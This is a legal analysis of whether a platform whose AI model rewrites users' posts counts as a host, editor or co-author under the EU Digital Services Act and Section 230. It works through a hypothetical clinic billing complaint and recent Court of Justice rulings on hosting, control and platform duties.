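# When a Platform's AI Rewrites What Users Say: Host, Editor or Co-Author in Law

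## What a rewriting model does and why its legal label matters

A rewriting model is an AI system that takes a user's text and outputs a changed version, such as a correction, a softer phrasing, a translation, a summary or a headline. Social networks, search engines and advertising systems now run such models on what people write, sometimes at the writer's request and sometimes without the writer's knowledge. The laws that determine who is legally responsible for online speech mostly assume that a user supplies the words and a service only stores them and passes them on.

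In the EU, the main law of this kind is the Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation 2022/2065, whose liability rules carry over from the e-Commerce Directive of 2000. In the US, it is Section 230, a 1996 statute that bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. Both laws predate the large-scale use of language models to edit users' sentences.

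The law could treat a platform that rewrites users' words as a host, an editor or a co-author. A host stores information supplied by a user at the user's request. An editor controls what is published and in what form. A co-author supplies part of the wording. The label affects who pays when a rewrite harms somebody, and it depends a good deal on the kind of tool.

### Sorting the tools

The choice of label depends most on who starts the rewrite, whether the author sees the result before other people do, and whether the original stays available. An author who starts the rewrite has asked for it, and one who sees the result first can refuse it. If the original stays available, readers can check the new version against it.

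| Tool | Who starts the rewrite | Does the author see it first? | What happens to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | The author | Yes | The author can restore it; readers get only the final text |
| Tone suggestion | The author, or the platform through a prompt | Yes | It disappears if the author accepts the suggestion |
| Automatic translation | The platform, unless the reader switches it off | No | One tap away for the reader |
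| Summary | Usually the reader or the platform | Usually not | It stays behind the summary |
| Platform-written headline | The platform | No | It stays in the post, away from the headline in search results |
| AI advertising text | The advertiser, by opting in | Yes, if the advertiser checks the preview | It stays in the ad as one text option among several |

Writing aids are among the easier cases to classify. According to Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac*, a Mac user can select a passage in most apps and websites and click Proofread, Rewrite or a tone such as Friendly or Concise. On an iPad, Apple lets the user switch between the new text and the old, or revert. If the user then posts the text to a social network, the network receives it already rewritten, so its claim to be a mere host is as strong as before. A rewrite button inside the network's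 own posting window is a harder case, because the company that stores the post has also helped word it.

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* that LinkedIn ran such a button for more than two years. They imagine a user who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education, presses "Improve my post", and gets back a call to "embrace the potential of AI". The user finds it more engaging and publishes it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that in July 2026 LinkedIn replaced its version, "Enhance your post", with a proofreader. Hari Srinivasan, the company's chief product officer, said the replacement "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice" (Tubefilter, 2026). Voice is an unreliable standard, though, because a rewrite can keep a user's casual manner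 and still drop the one word that made the sentence true.

Platforms can suggest changes of tone that users did not ask for. Nextdoor (2023), a social network for neighbourhoods, announced tests of two tools built on OpenAI's ChatGPT. One offered people writing a post a revised draft, which they could review and edit. The other proposed kinder wording when a comment triggered the site's "Kindness Reminder". Nextdoor wanted posts more likely to "drive positive community engagement", which is more the platform's aim than the author's.

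When a platform translates a post automatically, the author does not approve the result. Social Media Today reported that X made translation by its own model, Grok, available to all users worldwide in 2026, after phasing out Google Translate as its main provider. Readers can tap "Show original". They can also switch the feature off, but only one language at a time, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

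A reader may ask for a summary, as Apple's tools allow, or a platform may display one by default, as online shops do when they condense customer reviews. Unlike a summary of a single post, a summary of four hundred reviews has no one author who could object to it. The American law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) that such a summary may count as new content.

Authors have the least say over headlines. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram Is Generating Inaccurate SEO Bait for Your Posts* reported that Instagram was generating titles for users' posts without their knowledge, apparently to raise the posts in Google's rankings. The titles are in the page's code and appear only in search results, so authors don't see them while browsing Instagram. Engadget's *Instagram is generating SEO-bait headlines for its users' posts* reported that one description misidentified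 a board game as a different one. Meta, which owns Instagram, confirmed that it had begun using AI for these titles. Users can prevent them by turning off search indexing, but this makes the users harder to find. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) reports that Google has done the same to news publishers, testing AI-written headlines in search and adopting them in its Discover feed. Google called the search test a small experiment and said it had no plans to roll it out.

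Advertisers have to opt in to AI advertising tools, but the tools can still add claims the advertiser didn't write. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API* makes advertisers responsible for previewing the generated text and gives no warranty of its accuracy. An ad created through the main route stays paused by default until the advertiser activates it. Meta's sample starts from "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price" and adds four variants, one of which includes the phrase "an unbeatable price". Unlike "cheap", which is a loose description, "unbeatable" compares the price with every other seller's, and a competitor could contest it. Meta's *Advantage+ Creative* describes a related product that makes several versions of an ad and shows each account the one it is most likely to respond to, so two people may read different claims under one advertiser's name.

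### One complaint in four versions

Suppose a patient writes this post:

> I can't prove it, but I think the clinic may have billed me twice.

A rewriting model could turn it into any of the following.

- Version A corrects spelling. If the patient typed "clinc", the model supplies the missing letter and leaves everything else alone.
- Version B is more polite and makes the same claim: "I'd be grateful for advice. I can't prove it, but I think the clinic may have billed me twice."
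- Version C reads: "The clinic billed me twice."
- Version D is a headline that the platform generates for search results: "Clinic overcharges patients."

A rewrite is meaning-preserving if it does not change what the author asserts, about whom, or how firmly. Versions A and B meet this test. Version C fails because it states the patient's suspicion as fact. Version D changes much more. It turns a possible double bill into overcharging and one patient into patients in general, and its present tense suggests a habit. It also drops the word "me", so a reader cannot tell that the headline is based on one patient's suspicion.

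All five words of version C were in the patient's draft, and the model only deleted the rest. This will matter for every legal test. A rule based on whether the platform added wording would catch the harmless version B, which has a new opening sentence, but miss version C. A model could plausibly produce a rewrite like version C, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the models they tested shifted the opinion in users' posts even when instructed to preserve the meaning.

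Suppose version C goes online and the clinic never billed anyone twice. The clinic has lost business over a false accusation and wants a correction, and perhaps damages. It will look first to the patient, whose name is on the post. The patient was careful to say only what was defensible, but the rewritten post no longer shows that care. With version D, people may even blame the patient for a headline the patient has never seen. Readers also lose the patient's hedges, which helped them judge how much weight to give the complaint and which nobody can recover without the original.

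The platform and, often, a separate model supplier, as OpenAI was for Nextdoor, are on the other side. The platform chose the tool, its default settings and its instructions. The supplier will probably never hear of the clinic. The model may drop hedges because of how the supplier trained it or because of the platform's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues, for example, traced a slant in X's "Explain this post" feature to one guideline that X had written into the prompt. Neither the patient nor the clinic is well placed to find out whether the training or the instructions were responsible.

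### What follows from each label

Four legal ideas are needed before the labels mean anything.

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects an online service from liability for users' content, sometimes only if the service meets certain conditions. The EU's version for hosts, the hosting exemption, is in Article 6 of the DSA. According to Slaughter and May, a London law firm, a host is not liable for illegal content it stores for a user unless it actually knows of the content and fails to remove it quickly. American copyright law similarly protects a platform that takes material down after a rights-holder notifies it. *The Mutations of Machine Speech* (2026) describes that scheme and Section 230 as the two statutes on which the American platform economy rests. Section 230 has no take-down condition, so a platform that leaves a user's false accusation online after a complaint can still rely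 on it.

A safe harbour protects against publisher liability, under which someone who publishes a statement can be liable for it even though another person wrote it. For example, if a newspaper prints a reader's defamatory letter, the person defamed can sue the newspaper as well as the reader.

Negligence and strict liability differ in how much fault a claimant has to show. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. If the clinic sued the platform in negligence over version C, the argument would be about whether the company tested its model for dropped hedges, how often it found them, and what it did next. Strict liability makes a defendant liable for the harm however careful it was, so a good testing record would be no defence. The difference is large for language models because no amount of testing guarantees that the next output will be accurate. In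 *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo give, as one reason to bring generative AI under the DSA, that this would spare providers strict liability for the output of a "black box".

Losing a safe harbour does not make a platform liable. The clinic would still have to prove its case under ordinary law, for instance by showing that the statement was defamatory. People on both sides of the debate tend to treat losing the safe harbour as the same thing as being liable, which makes the label seem more important than it is. The label still matters a lot, because a safe harbour can end a lawsuit before anyone examines what the model did.

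A host is therefore usually safe from liability. Bassini and Palumbo write on Verfassungsblog that this is historically because intermediaries lack the editorial control that content providers such as publishers have. Rewriting weakens that rationale. In EU law, control and knowledge are separate grounds for losing the exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*, which cites a recent judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. A company that replaces a user's words plainly has some control over them, though few people would want that reasoning to apply to version A.

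The editor label carries the most liability, because an editor is liable as a publisher for the whole statement, including the parts the user wrote. Applied without limits, it would make a platform liable for a libel in which its software had only corrected a comma. The label fits version D much better, since there the platform decided to create a headline, chose its form and published it.

A platform treated as a co-author answers for its own words, and the user answers for the rest. This division is hard to apply to version C, where the platform only deleted text, though it sounds fair. The label can also affect which duties a platform has in Europe. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reports an argument by Hacker, Engel and Mauer that a user and a platform's AI tools jointly provide such content, which therefore falls outside the DSA. If they are right, the platform loses its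 exemption for that content, but the DSA's duties would seem to no longer apply to it either. Bassini and Palumbo see the duties and the protection as a stick and a carrot that belong together. A clinic that wanted a quick removal procedure might not be better off if the platform were a co-author rather than a host.

The same company can fall under different labels for different pieces of text. Instagram looks like a host when it stores a caption that a user typed, but like a speaker when it generates a title for search engines. Two different legal rules could therefore apply to the patient's post and the headline "Clinic overcharges patients", even if both appear on the same page. Crowell & Moring draws the same distinction when it advises platforms to keep hosting separate from generating and to label which text came from the user and which from the model. This is easy for a headline but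 much harder for version C, where a single sentence comes from both.

Legislators have not settled the matter. *The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* (Calvet-Bademunt and Barata, 2024) argues that a person who prompts, selects and publishes AI-made content is responsible for it as for any other post, and that the platform may keep its protection. But it describes the case in which a user's original content is "significantly modified by an integrated AI tool" as a specific matter that the DSA does not contemplate. The European Commission has since designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, this brings duties on risk and transparency but also exposes legal uncertainties about generative services. ChatGPT answers questions put to it, however, and its designation leaves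 open who is responsible for a reworded post. The question is also open in the United States, where, according to Crowell & Moring's assessment of August 2026, the courts have no settled precedent on whether Section 230 covers features that transform or summarise content.

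## Host in EU law: storage, neutrality and control

EU legislation defines hosting, and since 2010 the EU's Court of Justice has been deciding when a company no longer counts as a host. Two of its judgments from summer 2026 matter for rewriting models, although neither involved one. They make it hard to call a platform the host of a rewrite that changes what the user said, at least if the user never approved it. The law is much less clear if the user did approve it.

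### What the exemption covers

Article 6 of the *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2022) exempts a company from liability for information that a user provides and asks it to store, as long as the company does not actually know that the information is illegal or acts quickly once it finds out. For damages claims, the company must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. The exemption does not apply if the user acts under the company's authority or control, as an employee posting on its behalf might.

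These rules carry over from Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive, so judgments on the Directive are still the main guide to what they mean.

The numbered paragraphs of the DSA's preamble, called recitals, explain the law's purpose. They create no rules of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Under recital 18, a provider loses the exemption if, instead of processing users' information in a neutral, merely technical and automatic way, it takes an active role that gives it knowledge of that information or control over it. The exemption also does not cover information that comes from the provider itself, including information developed under its editorial responsibility, a phrase that EU media law also uses.

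Read by itself, that exclusion nearly settles version D of the clinic complaint, the headline "Clinic overcharges patients", which the platform wrote and the patient never saw. It helps less with version C, "The clinic billed me twice", because the platform made that version by deleting words, and it isn't clear that deleting words counts as developing information.

Under Recital 22, a host can gain knowledge of illegal content from its own investigations or from a sufficiently precise notice, but a general awareness that some users post illegal content is not enough. A host also does not gain specific knowledge just because it indexes posts automatically, offers a search function or recommends content based on users' profiles.

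*A Case Study of Judicial-Legislative Interactions* explains that the distinction in the case law between active and neutral hosts left companies unsure what would happen if they investigated content voluntarily. In response, Article 7 says that a provider does not lose the exemption solely because it looks for illegal content, diligently and in good faith, in order to remove it.

None of these provisions mentions a host that edits. The DSA expressly restricts modification for services that only transmit or cache information, but Article 6 has no equivalent. A platform could argue that hosts may therefore edit as they like, but the case law gives that reading little support, and it seems at least as likely that the legislators never considered that a host might want to edit.

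### From keyword adverts to recommended videos

The active-role test is older than the DSA. The Court developed it in disputes over advertising, shopping and video, which *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar delivered on 18 September 2025* (Szpunar, 2025) reviews in some detail. An Advocate General is a member of the Court who gives a reasoned, non-binding opinion before the judges decide.

In Google France (2010), advertisers chose keywords and Google showed their ads to people who searched for those words. The Court held that storing data selected by an advertiser can be hosting if the company's role is merely technical, automatic and passive. A match between a keyword and a search term did not by itself show that Google knew or controlled what the advertisers had entered. Advocate General Poiares Maduro had also reasoned that a search engine was neutral because its algorithms ranked sites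 by their relevance and not by Google's interest in any of them. The Court did not expressly adopt this criterion, but a similar one appeared in its reasoning sixteen years later.

L'Oréal v eBay (2011) is the older case closest to AI rewriting. The Court accepted that a marketplace can store sellers' offers, set the terms of its service, charge for it and give customers general information, and still be a host. But if it helps a seller by optimising the presentation of particular offers, or by promoting them, it takes an active role and cannot rely on the exemption for those offers. An AI button that improves the wording of a seller's description helps with presentation in the ordinary sense.

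Until recently, a platform could reasonably reply that automating its help to sellers left it as ignorant of their listings as any other host. The Court objected to assistance that gives the operator knowledge of the offers or control over them. An employee who helps a seller improve a listing learns what is in it, but a model can improve ten million listings without anyone at the company learning what is in any of them.

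YouTube and Cyando (2021) seemed to strengthen that reply. The Court held that a video platform does not fail the knowledge condition merely because it indexes uploads automatically, has a search function and recommends videos according to users' preferences. Using software to detect infringing videos did not make the platform active either. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, concedes that the Court was mainly discussing specific knowledge of illegal content, not control. That left the Court free to decide later that control was enough.

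### Coyote: control without awareness

Coyote System is a French company that warns drivers about events on the road. A driver presses an icon for a type of event, such as a police check, and can add a message or photograph. According to Szpunar, the report goes immediately to all users, who can press another icon if they think it is wrong. An algorithm merges overlapping reports and removes those that enough users have disputed. Coyote does not monitor the content of the reports.

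French law allows the authorities to order such services to hide users' messages about an area while police carry out certain checks there. An order can last up to two hours or up to twelve, depending on the kind of check, and can cover a radius of ten kilometres outside towns. Coyote objected that this would force it to carry out general monitoring of its users' messages. The e-Commerce Directive forbids governments to require such monitoring of hosts, so the objection could succeed only if Coyote was a host. The French Council of State referred the dispute to the Court of Justice, which joined it to a case about age checks on pornographic websites, in which the Czech company WebGroup was a claimant.

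Szpunar thought that the hosting exemption did not cover Coyote. In his view, Coyote fed drivers' reports into an algorithm that produced a single picture of the traffic, which he called a new "information layer", and gave users access to that, so it did not really store and circulate the reports themselves. He argued that the exemption should not cover a service that passes on a mixture in which the original contributions are no longer identifiable. He added that, even if this counted as storage, Coyote controlled the information through the criteria it had programmed into the algorithm.

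The Court based its judgment of 16 June 2026 on control rather than knowledge. ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case-Law Digest June 2026* (2026) reports that a company controlling stored information is not a host, even if automation means it never becomes aware of the information. A company can exercise this control by writing the conditions for broadcasting users' information into an algorithm in advance. A platform that does this can no longer rely on its ignorance of the information, as it could after L'Oréal.

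The Court accepted that a provider may use an algorithm to categorise and index information to make it more accessible and still be a host. But the provider has too much control to be a host if it uses an algorithm to decide, for its own benefit or that of its service, whether and how users' information is shown and what gets priority. The Belgian law firm De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* points out that the French court must decide whether Coyote's algorithm does this.

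A company that fails the test also loses its protection against general monitoring duties. Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026) cites paragraph 122 of the judgment for this and notes that the same protection is now in Article 8 of the DSA. These provisions would then not stop a member state from requiring the platform to check everything its users post. The Court added that France could ban the rebroadcasting of a well-defined set of reports even if Coyote was a host, since software can block such reports without anyone reading the rest.

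Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Linklaters' *EU* suggests that it could leave the hosting defence "largely nugatory" for many modern platforms, because they might forfeit it by using any automatic recommender or moderation system. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU Grand Chamber clarifies the 'coordinated field' and hosting liability* (2026) warns against overstating the judgment and reads the Court as concerned with algorithms that confer editorial control. Matheson's *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms* also reads the judgment narrowly. Matheson thinks basic recommendations remain compatible with hosting because the Court cited YouTube and Cyando without overturning it.

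EFF thinks the Court got the principle wrong, because every host has some control over users' content and a test based on that alone would leave little of the exemption. EFF argues that control should concern the content itself, and that the test should be who makes the information their own, not who decides how it appears. EFF also regrets that the judges omitted Szpunar's point about the information layer, which would have limited the ruling to services that build something new out of users' reports.

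This dispute is mostly about ranking, and its outcome matters less for rewriting. If the Court's test is as broad as Linklaters fears, a platform that rewrites posts in its own interest will probably fail it. Even under EFF's narrower test, changing a post's words is a much better example of control over content than changing its place in a feed.

Another remark in the judgment seems to help the case against platforms that rewrite what users say. The Court said that an operator which has set the conditions of broadcast in advance has control even if it makes no additional interventions to promote, modify or delete the information. On this view, modifying a user's information goes beyond what control requires, so it would be odd if a company that only filtered reports controlled them while one that reworded them did not. This is an inference, however, because nobody in the case asked the Court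 about rewording.

### Automated review and data protection

A month later the Court applied the knowledge half of the test in AGCOM v Google, a judgment of 16 July 2026 reprinted in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026). Italy bans gambling advertising, and its communications regulator, AGCOM, had fined Google €750,000 for allowing videos on five YouTube channels to promote gambling sites, and had ordered it to take down 630 videos. Google shared advertising revenue with the creator under a partnership agreement. For such agreements, Google examines a channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions.

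The Court held that this examination, whether by people or software, gave Google specific knowledge of the channels' essential content, even if Google had not reviewed every video. The Court thought Google could not reasonably have been unaware that the channels were mainly about gambling, so the exemption did not apply.

I doubt the judgment implies that a platform knows the content of every post it rewrites. The argument for that reading is that a rewriting model processes every word of a draft, which is more than Google did with the gambling channels.

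The Court contrasted Google's examination with the standard checks that YouTube applies to all uploads, and repeated that using software to detect illegal videos does not make a host active. A host also does not lose the exemption by learning of a particular illegal video by chance or from a complaint, because the rule on prompt removal would then have no purpose.

An automatic translator that runs on every post looks more like a standard check than like a decision to share revenue with someone. But it doesn't screen for illegal content, and it produces a new text from what it processes. EFF already complains that the Court inferred specific knowledge of illegal content from an eligibility review, and treating all machine processing as knowledge would be an even larger inference. Control is a stronger basis than knowledge for a case against a platform that rewrites posts.

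Some claims can proceed despite the exemption, even if the platform is a neutral host. In Russmedia, a Grand Chamber judgment of December 2025, the Court held that a marketplace operator cannot use the exemption to avoid potential liability under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for what users post, according to Matheson. The GDPR protects individuals, so a clinic run as a company would gain little from this. If the patient's post had named a doctor, the doctor might have a data protection claim over version C that the exemption could not block. The patient might have one too, because a post under their name that makes an accusation they never made is arguably inaccurate information about them.

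### Is a rewrite "provided by" the user?

The case against treating a rewriting platform as a host can be put as a short argument:

1. The exemption covers only information that the user provided.
2. A rewrite contains wording that the user did not provide.
3. Whoever chooses the wording controls the information.
4. So a rewriting platform is not a host of the rewrite.

A platform that wants the hosting exemption for an AI rewrite has to answer two arguments. The first is that the user did not provide the rewrite, which puts it outside the definition of hosting regardless of who controls it. The second is that the platform controls the rewrite and therefore has an active role, regardless of who provided the text. Szpunar's opinion in Coyote has the same structure.

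Article 6 limits the exemption to information from the user, and recital 18 confirms this by excluding information from the provider. This leaves open how much a platform can alter the information before it stops being the user's. Platforms routinely compress videos and change fonts, and it would be strange if a platform stopped being a video's host because it compressed the file. The law must allow some difference between what a user uploads and what other people see.

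The claim about wording is the weakest part. It has the same flaw as versions B and C, because it applies to the harmless rewrite but not to the false accusation. It is also true of every translation, however faithful.

The argument is stronger if it follows the legislation, which refers to information rather than wording. The patient provided the information that the clinic may have double-billed and that there was no proof. Version C conveys that the clinic did it, which the patient never said. On this reading, the platform can add a missing letter or even translate the whole text and still be storing the user's information, but not if it turns a suspicion into a fact. Szpunar's concern about contributions that are no longer identifiable supports this reading, since nobody could recover the patient's doubt from version C. However, he was writing about reports merged from many drivers, and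 the Court did not adopt that part of his reasoning.

A platform has a stronger claim to be hosting version C if the patient saw it and posted it. People post press releases, song lyrics and letters that a friend drafted for them, and a host does not normally ask who composed the text. On this view, the person who submits a text for storage provides it, so a patient who reads "The clinic billed me twice" and presses the button has provided that sentence. This seems right for the definition of hosting, but it would be less convincing if the platform published the rewrite by default and treated the patient's failure to object as a submission.

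A user's approval of suggested wording does not settle whether the platform controls it. The eBay sellers in L'Oréal had also provided their own offers, and the marketplace could still lose the exemption by helping them. The platform chooses the model and writes the instructions, and in practice these determine which sentence the patient sees, but the patient can refuse it. Szpunar stressed that hosting requires a user who starts the process and retains some control over it. He did not think that Coyote controlled a report merely because it had written the categories from which drivers choose.

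A menu of tones is a little like Coyote's icons, except that a driver who presses the icon for a police check knows what message will go out, while a patient who presses "Concise" does not know that the model will drop "I can't prove it". A preview fixes this only if the patient reads it with some care.

A platform's choice of wording is therefore good evidence of control when it publishes that wording without asking the user, and weaker evidence when the user makes the final decision. In L'Oréal the operator lost the exemption for the particular offers it had helped with, so a platform that rewrites one post should remain the host of the others, and of the original if it keeps a copy. The language in Coyote makes this less certain, because the Court asked whether the service as a whole could count as storage.

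### Interest, moderation and the older Directive

Platforms can object that a tool the user invokes serves the user. The Coyote test refers to algorithms that act in the interest of the operator or its service, and De Bandt treats this as decisive. A person who asks for help with grammar does so for their own purposes, and a tool that only corrects grammar is very different from an algorithm that decides which reports to show.

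The objection has some force, but L'Oréal limits it. The Court treated optimising an offer as an active role there, even though it plainly benefits the seller. When the Court restated that rule in AGCOM, a month after Coyote, it did not add a condition about whose interest the help served. The interests are also hard to separate, since the positive engagement that Nextdoor wanted from its rewriting tools may suit the author as well, and a company can nearly always say that a feature its users like is good for its service. A court would probably have to look at the tool's instructions. If they include making posts more engaging, the tool serves the operator at least in part, even if the user chose to use it.

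Article 7 offers platforms less protection. It could cover the scanning a moderation tool does before changing anything, if the tool is looking for illegal content. It might also cover a tool that deletes an unlawful threat from a longer post and leaves the rest. But most softening tools target rudeness, which is usually legal. A tool that replaces an insult with a politer sentence also goes beyond removal by publishing a new statement under the user's name. Article 7 prevents a platform from losing the exemption solely because of its investigations, but the objection here would be to the new sentence.

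The most technical objection is that both 2026 judgments interpret the Directive, whereas the DSA now governs hosting. Osborne Clarke points to Zalando v Commission, a September 2025 judgment in which the General Court, the EU's lower court, refused to apply the Directive's concept of an intermediary service provider to the DSA. The DSA's drafting history also gives platforms an argument because, according to EFF, the negotiators rejected proposals to take the exemption away from platforms that optimise, classify or otherwise promote content. But EFF doubts that the Court would have decided Coyote differently under the DSA, and Matheson notes that the newer law keeps the language of knowledge and control.

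This objection could matter a great deal for recommendation systems, but it may not help platforms at all with rewriting. Recital 42 of the Directive, on which the Court relied, describes a technical, automatic and passive service but does not mention information that the provider supplies, whereas Recital 18 of the DSA does. A platform that persuaded a court to set aside Coyote and look only at the newer law would still have to explain why a sentence its model composed did not come from the platform.

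### The clinic complaint

The platform is almost certainly not the host of version D. The patient neither provided the headline nor asked for it, so the platform fails the definition of hosting as well as the test of control. Its best defence would be the exception for indexing, as the headline is meant to help people find the post through a search engine. A label such as "medical billing" might well fall within that exception, but "Clinic overcharges patients" goes beyond indexing because it makes an allegation.

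Version A is at the other extreme. Correcting "clinc" leaves the patient's information unchanged, so the platform should remain a host whether or not it asked first. In Coyote, the Court was describing algorithms that determine what reaches the public and how, and restoring one letter is hard to read as that kind of control. A very literal reader could still object that spelling correction is neither categorisation nor indexing.

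The platform's case for the hosting exemption is weaker for Version B than it should be. The rewrite makes the same claim about the clinic as the patient's draft, which is a good reason to treat the platform as its host. But it also closely matches the kind of optimised presentation that took marketplaces outside the exemption in L'Oréal. If the patient asked for the politer version and approved it, the platform has a reasonable case. If the platform added the opening request for advice on its own initiative, it would struggle to call that sentence the patient's information. The practical stakes are low, though, because the clinic would be complaining about a cautious claim that the patient chose to make.

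With version C, the result depends on how the sentence was published. If the platform dropped the patient's doubts automatically, it should lose the exemption, because the patient did not provide the accusation and the platform's software selected it for publication. If the patient produced version C with Apple's writing tools and pasted it into the post, the platform is an ordinary host, even if the sentence is misleading. The law is unsettled where the patient used the platform's own rewrite button, glanced at the result and posted it. The platform can argue that the patient submitted the sentence, while the clinic can rely on L'Oréal. A court that gave weight to Coyote would probably ask what the platform had instructed its model to do, and whether the preview made it obvious that "I can't prove it" had been removed.

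## What the DSA requires of a platform that rewrites posts

A platform that loses the hosting exemption for a rewrite still has to follow the DSA's rules on how it treats users and the people they write about. But those rules mostly deal with removing posts or making them harder to find, and none explicitly covers changing a post's words. The patient in the clinic example may therefore have clearer rights if the platform deletes the complaint than if it turns the complaint into an accusation.

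### Duties that do not depend on the exemption

The DSA sets out its duties of care in a separate chapter from the liability exemptions, and regulators can enforce these duties with fines. According to recital 41, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the duties "are independent from the question of liability". A platform could therefore comply with every duty and still lose its liability exemption for version C, "The clinic billed me twice". It could also keep the exemption and be fined for breaching a duty.

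The DSA's duties grow with the type and size of the service. Every intermediary must publish clear terms. Hosts must also accept notices about illegal content and explain certain restrictions to users. Online platforms are hosts that spread users' information to the public at the users' request. Unless they are small businesses, they must also handle complaints and avoid deceptive design. The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large.

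A platform might try to avoid the DSA's duties with the same argument that deprives it of the exemption, that version C is not the patient's information. Because the DSA covers only intermediary services, the platform could say that publishing version C isn't hosting and falls outside the law. Recital 15 gives this some support, because a company that also offers other services owes the duties only for its intermediary services. But a social network would have to persuade a regulator that rewriting is a separate service rather than a step in posting. It also remains the host of the patient's draft, if it keeps one, and of everyone else's posts.

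### Is rewriting content moderation?

Some duties apply only to content moderation. Article 3(t) defines this as activities "aimed, in particular, at detecting, identifying and addressing illegal content" or information that breaks the provider's terms. It includes measures that affect the content's availability, visibility and accessibility, "such as demotion, demonetisation, disabling of access to, or removal thereof".

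Alteration is not on that list, but "such as" makes the list open-ended. A platform that replaces the patient's draft with version C has also made the draft unavailable, so the omission alone should not decide the matter.

The tool's purpose is a bigger obstacle to classing rewriting as moderation. If a platform bans insults and its model replaces one with a politer phrase, the platform is addressing information that breaks its terms, which can fairly naturally be read as moderation. Automatic translation and shortening posts to attract more readers do not address such information. The words "in particular" in the definition leave some room for other aims, but probably not enough to cover every change of style.

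As a result, a platform that rewrites posts to enforce its rules has to explain itself more than one that rewrites them to increase engagement, even though a user whose post broke no rules has more reason to object.

### Terms, reasons and complaints

Article 14 requires a provider's terms to describe "any restrictions that they impose in relation to the use of their service" as regards users' information, including the provider's moderation tools. Compulsory rewriting is probably a restriction, since users can no longer publish their own words, but an optional rewrite button is not. A sentence in the terms would still be weak protection, because "We may use AI to improve posts" would not tell the patient that "I can't prove it" had been removed from this post.

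Article 14 also requires providers to apply their restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' freedom of expression. This is the closest the DSA comes to requiring platforms to keep the author's meaning. A civility rule that might justify deleting an insult would hardly justify deleting the patient's doubts.

If rewriting counts as moderation, Article 15 also requires the platform to publish a yearly report with indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of its automated tools. The article does not define an error, so a platform could count the insults its model missed and leave out the posts whose meaning it changed.

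Article 17 gives users a right to a statement of reasons for "any restrictions of the visibility of specific items of information" they provided. Its examples are "removal of content, disabling access to content, or demoting content", which also leave out alteration. But showing readers only version C restricts the visibility of the patient's draft, because they cannot see it at all.

The platform's better defence is its reason for the change. Article 17 applies only if the platform acted because it considered the information illegal or contrary to its terms. A platform that shortened the post for readability can say it had no objection to the original. The patient could point out that the duty applies to a restriction "regardless of why or how it was imposed". But those words come from a sentence about when the duty starts, and they probably can't remove a condition stated in the Article's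 previous paragraph.

Recital 55 treats demotion and "shadow banning", where a platform blocks a user from a community without the user knowing, as restrictions of visibility. Silent rewriting raises the same concern about platforms acting without users' knowledge, and it also attributes to users words they did not write.

Article 20 requires platforms to let users complain, free of charge and for at least six months, about decisions to "remove or disable access to or restrict visibility of the information". Like Article 17, it applies only if the platform acted because it considered the content illegal or against its terms. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, so a person could compare the two versions, and the platform must reverse its original decision if the user's post was neither illegal nor against its terms. The six months run from the day the platform informs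 the user, so they never begin if the platform rewrites a post without telling the user.

### Silent and pre-ticked rewriting

Article 25 fits silent rewriting better because it does not depend on moderation or on any list of restrictions. It bars online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates the recipients of their service" or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Under Recital 67, this can happen "either on purpose or in effect", so the patient would not need to prove that the platform meant to mislead anyone.

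Someone who types a sentence and presses "Post" reasonably expects that sentence to appear. If the platform publishes a different one without warning, the patient has not made an informed decision to publish it. Readers may also have a complaint, because the DSA's definition of recipients includes people who use a service to find information, and the page leads them to believe that the patient made the accusation.

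A pre-ticked box is less clearly unlawful. Recital 67 lists "default settings that are very difficult to change" as a problem, but a visible box beside the "Post" button is easy to untick. The case against the platform is stronger if the setting is three menus deep, or if the platform offers its own version on a large bright button and the original as a small grey link. The recital also mentions choices that take more time than their alternatives, so X's translation feature, which readers can switch off only one language at a time, might be open to criticism.

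Article 25 does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers. A platform could argue that its dealings with an ordinary user fall under that directive. If the argument succeeded, a different law would apply and perhaps a different authority would enforce it, but the practice would not become lawful.

### Version C without notice

Suppose the patient posts the careful draft, and the platform's model shortens it to "The clinic billed me twice" and publishes that version without telling anyone. The DSA gives the patient and the clinic different remedies.

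| Remedy | The patient | The clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of illegal content (Article 16) | Yes, if version C is illegal | Yes, even without an account |
| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Only if the platform was enforcing the law or its terms | No, but the platform must tell the clinic what it decided about a notice |
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | On the same condition, or after sending a notice | Yes, once the platform has decided on its notice |
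| Out-of-court dispute body (Article 21) | Where Article 20 applies | Where Article 20 applies |
| Complaint to the national regulator (Article 53) | Yes, for example under Article 25 | Yes, if it uses the service |
| Compensation for a breach of the DSA (Article 54) | Yes, for a loss that the breach caused | The same, if it uses the service |

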